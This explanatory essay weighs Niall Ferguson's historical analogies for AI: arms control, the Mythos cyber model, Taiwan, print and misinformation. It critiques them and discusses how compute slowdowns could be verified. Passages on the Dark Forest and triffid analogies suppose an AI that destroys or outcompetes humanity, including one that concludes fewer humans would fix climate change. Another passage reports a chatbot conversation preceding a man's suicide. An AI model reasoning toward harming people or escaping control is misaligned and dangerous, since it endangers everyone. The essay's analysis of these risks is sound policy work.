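# Niall Ferguson's historical analogies for artificial intelligence and its risks

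## How does Ferguson use the past to think about AI?

Niall Ferguson is a Scottish-born historian at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University. Since the early 2020s he has written often about artificial intelligence, nearly always comparing it to something from the past, such as nuclear weapons, the printing press, pandemics, financial crashes, or the engines that replaced horses. Each comparison is a historical analogy, an argument that because a present case resembles a past one in some respects, it will resemble it in others. Governments have to decide what to do about AI with very little experience of it, so the comparison they choose can shape their policy.

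Ferguson came to AI from financial and diplomatic history, and his writing about it draws on several of his books. *The Square and the Tower* (2017) is a history of networks and hierarchies that covers the printing press at length. *Doom* (2021) is about disasters and how governments handle them. He is also the biographer of Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, who worried about AI for much of his last years. Ferguson was a Bloomberg Opinion columnist from 2020 to 2024, according to the Milken Institute. He then moved to The Free Press, an American online outlet. Wiseman (2024) announced the move on June 18 in *Niall Ferguson Joins The Free Press*. Ferguson also has his own newsletter and runs Greenmantle, an advisory firm that sells economic and political forecasts.

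### Applied history

Ferguson calls his method applied history, the use of past cases to clarify present policy problems. He and the political scientist Graham Allison set it out in 2016 in the *Applied History Manifesto*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center. They wrote that most historians start with a past event and try to explain it, while applied historians start with a present problem and search the past for clues about what is likely to happen and what might help. They wanted the White House to have a council of historical advisers alongside its council of economic ones. Their best example of applied history was Ben Bernanke, a serious student of the Great Depression who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crash.

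Ferguson takes his approach to history from R. G. Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher of the 1930s. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2025), he paraphrased Collingwood as saying that historians reconstruct past thought and set it beside present thought to understand their own situation. For example, Ferguson complained that most bankers in 2008 had started work around 1982 and knew only the financial history of their own careers, which contained nothing like the 1930s or the 1970s.

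Ferguson doesn't claim that his method can predict the future with certainty. At a 2026 Hoover Institution webinar, he described applied history as "induction at scale", meaning pattern recognition across many cases, without equations and with a probability attached to each forecast. His firm, Greenmantle, aims to get between 66 and 75 percent of its predictions right. It grades its own predictions and keeps its reports private, so outsiders can't check its success rate. Ferguson did volunteer some failures. In 2023 his team had plenty of past recessions to compare, but it chose the wrong common variable, inflation-adjusted credit growth, and forecast a recession that never came.

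### How an analogy supports a policy

In the manifesto, Allison and Ferguson recommend a way to avoid that kind of mistake, which they took from the Harvard historian Ernest May. A person writes the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper, draws a line down the middle, and lists similarities on one side and differences on the other. They advise anyone who can't find three of each to ask a historian.

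That is a sensible start, but using the comparison to support a policy takes one more step. Whatever made the policy work in the past case has to appear in the "similar" column. If the cases differ on that point, the argument can fail no matter how many other similarities there are.

Ferguson's reasoning about Iran shows both the use and the risk of historical analogy. In the 2025 interview, days after American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites, he compared Iran with North Korea, which got the bomb after several American presidents had held back from attacking it. By 2017, he said, North Korea had enough weapons to terrify its neighbors. Iran had no such weapons and not even air defenses. A preventive strike depends on the target being unable to hit back hard, so on his account the case for striking Iran was stronger than the case for striking North Korea had been in 2017. He added that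 nobody could yet know the outcome. In the war of 2026 Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a way of hitting back that the comparison with North Korea did not bring to mind. Ferguson told the Hoover Institution audience that Greenmantle had not expected the strait to stay closed for so long.

The same test can be applied to a comparison he made for AI in a 2024 Bloomberg column, which also ran in BQ Prime as *Resistance Is Futile, But Maybe Not With AI*. Ferguson wrote that organized resistance to new technology usually fails. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms from 1811, were well organized, but the authorities crushed them. He argued that political resistance can succeed if both the public and the elites become alarmed, and gave human cloning as his example. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, he wrote, the United States passed the Human Cloning Prohibition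 Act in 2003. He was wrong about this, because the House of Representatives passed the bill but the Senate never did, so it did not become law.

The alarm over cloning was real, so the comparison is still worth testing. Both cases involve public unease about a technology that imitates human beings, but they differ greatly in money and demand. According to the same column, ChatGPT had 100 million users and Microsoft had put $13 billion into its maker, OpenAI. Restraint on cloning cost little because no industry of that size stood to lose from a ban on cloned people. A general ban on AI would not have that advantage. Ferguson drew a narrower conclusion, that lawmakers might come under pressure to restrict uses such as deepfakes of real individuals, and the cloning precedent fits that conclusion better.

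### What he has written, from 2021 to 2026

Ferguson was not an alarmist about AI at first. In the June 2021 Conversations with Tyler episode *Niall Ferguson on Why We Study History*, he discussed two futures popular with futurists, human extinction and a "singularity" in which converging technologies produce superhuman beings. He thought both very improbable and expected something more mundane.

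Two years later he was taking extinction more seriously. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in Time magazine that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone, and had called for a worldwide halt. Ferguson (2023), in *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, thought the warning worth hearing, but gave a halt about as much chance as the failed American plan of 1946 to put nuclear research under international control. He presented himself as a disinterested judge because he had no investments in AI and it did not threaten his livelihood. He wrote that large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, could manage passable journalism, but that journalism was only his hobby and no existing AI could write a better biography of Kissinger than he could.

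The main reason he gave for that last claim was that many of the documents were not machine-readable. That is a point about scanning, and it was never going to protect biographers for long. (The column is also partly a joke. A few paragraphs later he called GPT-4, the OpenAI model of the day, much smarter than himself.)

The 2024 column is the calmest of the series. In it, Ferguson insisted that breathtaking technology does not make history obsolete. He went over the familiar history of chip prices, stock market bubbles, and workers adapting to machines over three centuries without protracted mass unemployment. He still thought white-collar employment would probably shrink.

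By June 2026, Ferguson was no longer calm about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover working paper, Ferguson (2026) described two barely controlled races, one among American companies and one between the United States and China, and called for an arms control agreement between the two governments. He had also changed his mind about his own profession, and found it "quite plausible" that he was "essentially a mid-twentieth-century horse." His evidence was what particular products could already do. Google's Gemini could now write well-researched historical articles very fast, with only occasional fabrications. Ferguson, who owns a forecasting firm, also wrote that forecasting systems seemed to be matching the best human forecasters.

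A month later, Ferguson and Levin argued in *The Death of History* that algorithms and AI had helped bring Holocaust denial into the mainstream and that historians had lost the fight against it. The Free Press quoted Ferguson as saying, "I have failed utterly." By that summer, then, he thought that AI might do historians' work and that it was drowning out what they told the public.

Ferguson (2026) published *AIpocalypse Now* on September 23, after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower progress in AI capabilities and his main rivals had agreed. Ferguson distrusted their sudden agreement but thought the alarm was justified. He cited recent evidence of what the companies' models could do in pursuit of an objective, and Anthropic's report that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

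Another piece of his evidence is much weaker. He asked five chatbots for the probability that AI would kill all humans within ten years, and wrongly concluded that their own estimates ranged from below 10 percent to above 50 percent. Four of them gave estimates, and the highest was about 10 percent. The fifth, Gemini, declined to give its own estimate, and the figure above 50 percent came from its description of what some researchers believe. In any case, a chatbot's guess is poor evidence of how likely extinction is.

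### Aliens and other fiction

Ferguson considers science fiction part of a historian's work, though historians tend to dismiss it. At the Hoover Institution webinar, he explained that forecasters cannot learn from history what the next technological breakthrough will be, so they also need a "science fiction variable."

In his 2023 column, Ferguson wrote that whether AI resembles the bomb depends on your taste in science fiction. Readers who think of *The Terminator* picture Skynet, a defense computer that tries to exterminate humanity. Readers of Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* picture "digients," helpless digital pets that learn slowly and that people are tempted to abuse. Ferguson's own choice was *The Dark Forest* (2008), by the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin, in which a ruthless and technologically superior species, the Trisolarans, sets out to invade Earth. He wrote that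 with AI, the aliens don't have to travel to Earth because we are building them here.

Ferguson makes two claims with that image, the first about what language models are. He argued that the term "artificial intelligence" is misleading because it suggests a synthetic version of the human mind. He proposed "inhuman intelligence," which people have designed and trained to sound like us. He found some support in an account he quoted from the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who explained that a model such as ChatGPT produces an essay by repeatedly working out what word should plausibly come next. Fluent prose therefore doesn't prove that a model has a humanlike mind, which is a useful warning even without the comparison to aliens.

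The second claim, about conflict, rests almost entirely on the novel. Liu's "cosmic sociology" starts from the axioms that survival is a civilization's first need and that civilizations keep growing while the matter in the universe stays constant. It also assumes that no civilization can be sure of another's intentions and that a weaker one may suddenly leap ahead. The safest course is therefore to strike first. Ferguson took the core lesson to be that the aliens must destroy us if we don't quickly destroy them.

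The analogy applies to AI only if a model wants to survive, competes with us for resources and is beyond our control. GPT-4 in 2023 was a poor match for the Trisolarans, because it learned language from billions of human web pages and a company on Earth could test, retrain or switch it off, though those controls are imperfect. Ferguson did sketch a motive, in which a model trained on warnings about climate change might conclude that the remedy is fewer humans. But he focused on the danger that people would use language models to deceive each other until society tore itself apart. Liu's axioms don't apply to this kind of human misuse.

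Ferguson also drew on John Wyndham's 1951 novel *The Day of the Triffids*, asking why GPT-4 or its successor might "turn triffid on us." This may be the better comparison. In the novel, people profitably farm dangerous plants for their oil, until most of humanity goes blind and the plants gain the advantage. The triffids are a threat even if they don't hate us, because we have come to depend on something that is safe only while we hold the advantage.

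Ferguson returned to the alien analogy in 2026, closing the Hoover paper with a warning that we could be destroyed by an alien intelligence that had no need to invade because we had made it. He paired this with Kissinger's 2018 suggestion that AI might do to the achievements of the Enlightenment what a Spanish culture they could not comprehend did to the Incas. Kissinger's comparison is stronger as applied history because the conquest of Peru actually happened. It is still imperfect, because the Spaniards were human beings whose motives a historian can reconstruct from what they left behind.

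### A technology without a full precedent

In *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, Ferguson (2026) conceded in August that although economic history is full of world-changing technologies, none, going back to fire, had "the potential to replace humans altogether." Since history was "pretty much dead," he said, he would use science fiction as his guide.

The Belfer Center manifesto suggested that the charter of its proposed council begin with a remark by the Greek historian Thucydides, that future events will resemble past ones "so long as men are men." In the 2025 interview, Ferguson still held that the human condition had changed little. On this view, precedent is useful because human nature stays the same and humans keep making the decisions. A machine that could take over those decisions would remove this reason for relying on the past. That would most weaken the reassurance in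 his 2024 column that workers have found new jobs for three centuries, because the machines of that period replaced only some kinds of labor and people remained better than machines at the rest.

Much of Ferguson's approach survives, though, because investors, presidents, voters and generals are still people, and applied history was built to study how people behave in a mania or an arms race. The concession weakens analogies used to predict what AI itself will do, or what will happen once nobody needs human labor.

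Fiction can't fill that gap the way past cases can. Nobody chose the outcomes of past cases to suit a story, and enough of them give a rough idea of how often things go wrong. A novel can raise a possibility but can't show how likely it is. Readers can still check a novel's assumptions, as Ferguson did in August with Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, the source of Elon Musk's prediction that AI will make work optional. He identified four assumptions: that AI brings limitless abundance, that its priorities match those of humans and similar species, that intergalactic travel is possible, and that the universe holds many civilizations. He called the first two very unlikely and said the other two probably required breaking the laws of physics. He did not examine *The Dark Forest* in the same way, though it also assumes a universe full of civilizations.

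Ferguson soon moved from fiction to historical disasters. The September essay appeared under a warning that AI could bring the next 9/11, the next global financial crisis, the next pandemic and perhaps the next world war.

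## What does the comparison with nuclear weapons imply for governing AI?

Ferguson compared AI with nuclear weapons in April 2023, when two proposals to stop AI development were in the news. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 15,000 others had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on models more powerful than the best then available. Yudkowsky wanted a complete worldwide halt. Ferguson tested both proposals against the history of nuclear and biological weapons, where people knew early on that the research could lead to mass death.

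The history of arms control gave Ferguson little hope for a total freeze on AI development, and he expected little even from a six-month pause. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear research under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons, and the superpowers eventually shrank their arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, but the Soviets never stopped their biological weapons research.

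This is a good argument against a freeze, but the same record gives some support to less ambitious agreements. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

Ferguson pointed out that AI differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies do most of the research. According to the Stanford report he cited, companies had produced 32 significant machine-learning models and universities three. Private investment in AI came to $92 billion in 2022. "Good luck turning all that off," he wrote. This difference matters for treaties too, because governments owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit, but a government that signs an AI treaty also has to make its companies comply.

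### Mythos and the atomic monopoly

The title of the 2026 Hoover paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, echoes Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957). In Ferguson's summary of that book, Kissinger saw that nobody would believe a threat of all-out nuclear war because the risk of Armageddon was so high. Kissinger later co-wrote *The Age of AI* (2021), and in the last year of his life he recommended that the United States and China negotiate limits on AI. Ferguson's proposal for arms control follows that recommendation.

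The paper's immediate cause was Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was very good at breaking into software. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash any computer using the system. Mythos also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Anthropic gave access to more than 50 large organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, through a program called Project Glasswing. Ferguson thought such a model favors attackers in the short run, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to patch them all.

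Ferguson concluded that the world was entering a period like August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He wrote that for at least six months, America would have Mythos and China would not.

Ferguson called the analogy "admittedly imperfect," and it is weakest on how long a lead lasts. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and Ferguson thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might have done so already. Even with the help of spies, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories to get its bomb, whereas someone who obtains a copy of a model needs only the computers to run it. If the American lead gives Washington bargaining power, it has months to use it, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty took years to negotiate.

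A short monopoly could still be dangerous. A speaker on a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast observed that the United States dropped the only atomic bombs ever used in war while it had a monopoly on them. Once other countries had the bomb, using it became too risky. By the same reasoning, if China catches up in AI, a cyberattack between the two governments might become less likely. But this would not deter criminals, because they have no cities or power grids of their own to lose.

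### Taiwan in the role of Cuba

Ferguson worries about how China's leaders see the American lead in AI. President Xi can't count on the United States to be as restrained as Truman's government was in the late 1940s, so he may be tempted to move first. The obvious target is Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces nearly all of the most advanced semiconductors. Without invading, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, and the Americans would have to decide whether to fight about it.

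Ferguson calls the present rivalry Cold War II and expects this "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis" to be its equivalent of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. He believes the crisis is much closer than most experts assume, because the longer China waits, the longer it is exposed to an American cyberattack.

Ferguson's evidence for Chinese fear is reasonable. The head of China's state security had called for more work on preventing risks from frontier technologies. But this falls far short of showing that Xi is planning a preemptive move, and Ferguson relies on his reading of Xi's psychology to make that claim.

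One of his numbers is also less certain than he presents it. He writes that TSMC's factories give the United States an eleven-fold advantage in computing power, so American threats to destroy them in a Chinese takeover "ring hollow." His source, Anthropic, wrote that America would have about eleven times China's computing power *if* it tightened its export controls. His argument doesn't depend on the number, since the United States relies on those factories either way.

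The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis leaves out how that crisis ended. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey. A crisis over Taiwan would be harder to settle with a quick trade because nobody can withdraw TSMC's factories as Khrushchev withdrew his missiles. This strengthens Ferguson's case for talking before a crisis starts.

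### Warheads, reactors and the Mafia

Ferguson also draws on nuclear history to suggest which uses of AI will prevail. Scientists discovered fission in 1938 and needed little more than five years to build a bomb, but the first nuclear power station did not open until 1951. To show which of the two people have built more of since, he cites about 12,300 warheads and 436 working reactors.

Comparing the number of warheads with the number of reactors is striking but not very informative, because a reactor is an enormous plant that can power a city for decades, while a warhead fits in a truck. Ferguson's better evidence for the neglect of peaceful nuclear power is its share of the world's electricity, which fell from 15.5 percent in 1996 to 8.6 percent in 2022. The warhead count is also partly good news, because it is down from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. And his own figures from 2023 show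 that AI already has a huge civilian industry, which nuclear power did not have in 1945.

Ferguson compares the race among AI companies to *The Godfather*. He sees roughly five leading companies as the five Mafia families of New York, fighting over a new market while the government looks on helplessly. He thinks Project Glasswing was really a threat to Anthropic's rivals. The comparison captures how little regulation there is, but AI companies have shareholders, public addresses and lawyers, and a court can fine them. Even the Mafia lost its ruling "Commission" to the trials of the mid-1980s, as Ferguson notes.

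Elsewhere in the paper, Ferguson mentions a nuclear precedent that suits the companies better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. He quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who says such bodies work when they have independent expert assessment, real consequences for staying out, broad participation, and the backing of regulators, insurers or courts. AI had no comparable body in June 2026.

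### What Ferguson would do

Ferguson proposes a remedy for each race. He wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, because criminals and hostile states are certain to use them. He says the models are "not a consumer product" and companies should never have sold them as cheap chatbot subscriptions. He wants the two governments to move to détente, an easing of tension between countries that remain rivals, based on an arms control agreement that covers AI. They would use their joint lead to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading to anyone else.

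The first remedy, a ban on releases, would do little for the second problem. A ban would make it harder for criminals to get a dangerous model, but companies could still build stronger ones and give them to the Pentagon. Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, yet by Ferguson's account the model alarmed Beijing.

The slowdown Amodei called for in September 2026 was a different idea, which included outside evaluators inside each company, common safety standards, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Ferguson reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, accused Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel. Ferguson's own proposal is open to the same objection, because competitors who agree not to sell better products are normally breaking the law. The government would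 therefore have to authorize and supervise the deal.

### The cost of empire

Ferguson made a separate case for restraint in *Foreign Affairs* on October 20, 2026. His co-authors were Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had written *The Age of AI* with Kissinger. Huxiu published a Chinese translation of the essay, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), and Infobae published a Spanish summary, *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026).

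They argue that the United States and China are building AI empires. Other countries come to depend on American or Chinese models, chips and data centers, whose owners can switch them off or change their prices. But empires usually wear out from the cost of holding them rather than fall to a challenger.

Their most useful example is HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship of 1906 so advanced that it made the rest of Britain's own fleet obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as its government was introducing old-age pensions. In their "trilemma", a great power can have only two of three things: a technological lead, worldwide commitments and generous welfare. The winner of the AI race may simply be the country that can afford it. In 2024, according to Huxiu, the United States spent about $881 billion on interest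 and $874 billion on defense. AI arms control would ease this financial pressure, perhaps with limits on models that can design biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, though they admit that oversight would be difficult.

This argument has one advantage over the Hoover paper's because it gives Washington a selfish reason to slow down. In a reply, Andrew Watt, who writes about the European economy, said that Ferguson has "limitations in understanding economic issues." Watt argues that the essay confuses real resources with debt. He doesn't accept that American debt is a crushing burden, because a country that borrows in its own currency can always pay the interest. He has a point about the British precedent, because Britain after 1945 badly needed dollars, which it couldn't print. Still, spending on data centers uses up electricity and engineers, and printing dollars doesn't produce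 more of either.

The Chinese editors raised a different objection in their preface, writing that calling China an empire reflects Western ideological bias. This is a minor point, but an American negotiator would be wise to avoid the word.

### Could anyone check?

Nuclear arms control depends on counting. Satellites can spot missile silos, and bomb fuel is hard to make and hard to hide. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that none of this works for AI. Their paper, for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American national security think tank, is aimed at AI arms control in general and not at Ferguson. They point out that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory." (They also disclose that Claude wrote most of the section that makes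 this point.)

An AI model is a file that can be copied, and nobody can recall it once a company has published it. Chips are easier to control, because only a few factories can make the best ones and a large data center is hard to hide.

Dodge and Hochberg don't think that chips are open to inspection either, yet they want the United States to deny them to China, which also requires knowing where they go. They note that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. A treaty would face the same evasion, and it would also need inspectors inside Chinese data centers. But evasion serious enough to defeat a treaty would also weaken export controls.

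Counting chips is worthwhile only if progress depends on them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. If he is right, models would keep getting stronger as algorithms improved, even under a treaty that capped the computing power used to train each one. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit on a company's total supply would make more sense than a limit on each model.

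How much would such a limit slow things down? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If that is about right, halving the computing power while labor stays the same would slow progress by roughly 27 percent, which is far from a freeze. The labor in the formula includes work done by AI, so better models could offset some of the slowdown.

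Researchers have started to work out how to verify a slowdown of this kind. Under the scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), companies would log every job their chips run and publish the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 percent to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is too easy to cheat, but they think extra audits could keep the error to about 6 percent.

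Anthropic has gone some way toward this voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power and promises to let in evaluators from several organizations. But even a willing company keeps some information secret. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the speed of Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Chinese government would presumably disclose less to American inspectors.

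### Would China want a deal, and keep it?

Ferguson and his opponents, Dodge and Hochberg, both think China has a reason to want arms control because it is behind. Ferguson writes that the Soviets weren't ready to discuss limits until they had caught up, but that China needs limits now because it is vulnerable to an American attack. Dodge and Hochberg think China would sign an agreement, cheat, and gain ground while the Americans obeyed the rules. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control, and they could have added Ferguson's example of the Biological Weapons Convention. They would rather the United States deny China the technology and advance as fast as possible.

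Cheating is a serious worry, and Ferguson doesn't have much of an answer to it. But Dodge and Hochberg say that China is planning to invade Taiwan, and they never ask whether cutting off China's chips would make it invade sooner.

The Baruch Plan is a difficult precedent for Ferguson because the Soviet Union, which was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, rejected it. He thinks China should behave differently because Trump's administration is more frightening than Truman's was. Yet he also predicts that the same fear might lead China to move against Taiwan. Fear could push China towards an agreement or towards conflict, and we can't tell which from the analogy.

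Beijing has signaled suspicion. In September 2026 the two governments said they would resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reported that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television had warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Ferguson's plan depends on Beijing seeing an agreement as protection, but at least some people there suspect it would be used against China.

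Rival superpowers still share an interest in limiting proliferation. Graham Allison (2024), Ferguson's co-author on applied history, notes that each superpower in the first Cold War would have liked to be the only one with the bomb, but that its next best choice was to be one of two, so they worked together to stop others from getting it. The same logic supports Ferguson's non-proliferation regime for models like Mythos, although a published model would spread faster than any bomb.

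Others would start with smaller steps. Scott Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, writes that the United States and China can't yet agree on what AI's most serious risks are, so a full treaty may be too ambitious. He thinks they can cooperate without trust, and that doing nothing would be worse, since a model that helps terrorists is dangerous whichever country it comes from. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

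Ferguson could have drawn more support for this approach from nuclear history. Within a year of the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. The Soviet Union signed even though it was well behind in strategic weapons. The treaty covered tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and left out underground tests mainly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Violations of a rule about releasing models could also be detected from outside, because everyone can see when an American or Chinese company publishes one, though outsiders wouldn't see a model that either government kept for its army.

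## What does the comparison with the printing press say about AI?

Ferguson mainly compares the printing press with the internet. He developed this comparison in *The Square and the Tower*, five years before ChatGPT, and he objected when a colleague applied it to AI in 2023. It still shapes what he says about AI, because he thinks social media did to America some of what print did to early modern Europe, and he expects language models to make those effects worse.

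### Print and the Reformation

In the book's title, the square stands for networks and the tower for hierarchies. Before Gutenberg, the Catholic Church had great influence over what Europeans could read about God, because books were scarce and mostly in Latin. Print let Martin Luther reach readers all over Germany before the Church could silence him. In a 2018 interview excerpted in History News Network's *Niall Ferguson says we should be alarmed by the polarization*, Ferguson said Luther naively expected people who could read the Bible in their own language to form a "priesthood of all believers." Instead, Europe went through 130 years of escalating religious conflict, ending in the Thirty Years War. Prospect noted in its review of the book that Protestants also fought each other.

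The press spread false beliefs as well. Ferguson said that the idea of burning witches went as viral as anything Luther wrote, and that burnings were more likely in places with more presses.

That correlation doesn't show that presses caused the burnings. The best-known manual for witch-hunters, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, appeared in the 1480s, but the worst of the trials came about a century later. *Witch Trials* (2018), by the economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ, uses records of more than 43,000 people tried for witchcraft and finds that trials were most intense where Catholics and Protestants competed for followers. Print may therefore have done more harm by helping to split the Church than by spreading fear of witches, which would fit Ferguson's larger story.

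Ferguson thinks the internet resembles print because both are hard to control from the center. Telegraphs and telephones ran through hubs, and whoever controlled a hub had power over everyone connected to it. In a Hoover Institution interview about the book, he called the analogy between print and online networks "close," except that the modern change was happening ten times faster. He also points out in the book that print created no billionaires and Gutenberg was soon ruined, while the internet made a few companies enormously rich.

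At the time, Ferguson was optimistic that open societies would adapt to the new networks better than closed ones, partly because they were more likely to regulate the big technology companies sensibly.

### From the internet to AI

The economist John Cochrane applied the comparison to AI on a broadcast published by the Hoover Institution (2023). He said that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, the steam engine or the computer, and that all three turned out tremendously well in the end. He also thought the Catholic Church would have regulated the press to stop misinformation, given the chance.

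Ferguson answered, "I don't think AI is identical to the printing press," and turned to the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. He had a better reply in his own book. The benefits that print brought "in the end" came too late to help the people who died in the Thirty Years War. Cochrane was also wrong about the Church, which did try to control printing. Rome issued an Index of Forbidden Books in 1559, and printers in Protestant cities ignored it.

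Ferguson links print to AI through social media. He told Cochrane that if social media drove people crazy in 2016, they should wait and see what language models could do in 2024. In his column that month, he quoted a Hoover colleague, Manny Rincon-Cruz, who said that language models don't manipulate atoms or bits but "manipulate us." Ferguson wrote that models this good at imitating human beings could drive us individually insane and collectively into civil war. His evidence included the case of a Belgian father who killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot about climate change. That case is a serious warning about what a chatbot can do to a vulnerable person, but it is weak evidence that chatbots can start a civil war.

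He has not held this view consistently. In a 2025 interview with Gardels, *America Is In A Late Republic Stage Like Rome*, he called language models "a toy" that produces fake human content. He was more worried about AI for scientific research, which might design new viruses. He still thought networks were dividing Americans, and compared the division to the one between Catholics and Protestants in the Glasgow he grew up in, where the two groups barely spoke and did not intermarry. But he blamed the structure of the internet for the division among Americans, not AI.

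### The deepfakes of 2024

In his 2023 column, Ferguson predicted that people would use GPT-4 to flood the 2024 election with deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. Some did appear, including a January 2024 robocall that used a faked version of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

The expected flood of AI misinformation did not come in the 2024 elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined the uses of AI that *Wired* had recorded in elections around the world that year. Half of them were not meant to deceive anyone, and the deception in the other half would have been cheap to produce without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content on political and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers found around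 the year's major elections.

Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and no list can include deepfakes that nobody noticed. Still, this is very different from what Ferguson described. He was thinking about supply, and AI did make fakes cheaper to produce, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that demand matters more. People who want to believe something bad about a politician will accept a crude fake or a real video with a false caption, and both were plentiful before GPT-4.

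### "The Death of History"

By July 2026 Ferguson had returned to the subject of false information with a narrower and better documented case, written with John-Clark Levin, an AI researcher who also advises Greenmantle. They argue that Holocaust denial has changed form. The old deniers wrote pseudo-scholarly books with footnotes, which historians could check and refute. In 2000 David Irving lost his libel case against Deborah Lipstadt after expert historians exposed the distortions in his work. The new "anti-history" comes as jokes, rants and clips a few seconds long, which often make no factual claim to refute.

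AI recommendation algorithms pick out enraging videos and show them to the people most likely to react. Propagandists use AI to make images and to translate Hitler's speeches into English in his own voice. AI bots fill the comments, so young viewers think almost everyone agrees.

Ferguson and Levin have good evidence that the platforms police this material badly. They cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found a visible user-written correction on only two of the 100 most-viewed posts denying the Holocaust on X. Posts that did get a correction had already received about 78 percent of their views when it appeared. The evidence on how much of the problem is due to AI is much weaker. Ferguson and Levin give no figure for the share of comments that come from bots, and their most influential examples, such as the streamer Nick Fuentes, are people. In their survey data, 18 percent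 of voters aged 18 to 22 think Jews have a negative impact on the United States, against about 6 percent of those 45 and over. That difference is alarming, but the data can't separate the effect of AI from that of podcasts, politics or the war in Gaza.

As a remedy, they want new ways for users to prove they are human, preferably biometric systems that don't reveal a person's name, because passport checks would help governments track dissidents. They admit that these systems are still quite flawed. Ultimately they put their hope in public virtue, and want people to stigmatize watching and sharing "rage bait" as they do littering or smoking indoors.

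The smoking example supports tougher measures than stigma alone, since taxes and laws against smoking in restaurants also helped. A platform that earns money from angry viewers has little reason to stop provoking them while it waits for them to become more virtuous.

The essay drew several replies. Bernard-Henri Lévy (2026) thought the battle was only beginning. Stephanie Courouble Share, a historian of Holocaust denial, agreed that the media had changed but not that historians had been defeated. In *Have Historians Really Failed in the Fight Against Holocaust Denial?* (2026), she points out that the old deniers had publishers, conferences and sometimes the backing of a state, as at the Tehran conference of 2006, so they were never just cranks in basements. Today's influencers recycle their arguments. She says that historians' job was to establish what happened and that they did it. She is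 right that this is a different job from winning an argument on TikTok, which few historians have tried. Victor Davis Hanson, writing in The Free Press, blamed historians' silence and noted that they could use the same technology to correct the record.

There is some evidence for Hanson's view. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular arguments with facts. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The participants had agreed to a conversation, unlike a teenager scrolling through clips, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that facts don't change minds.

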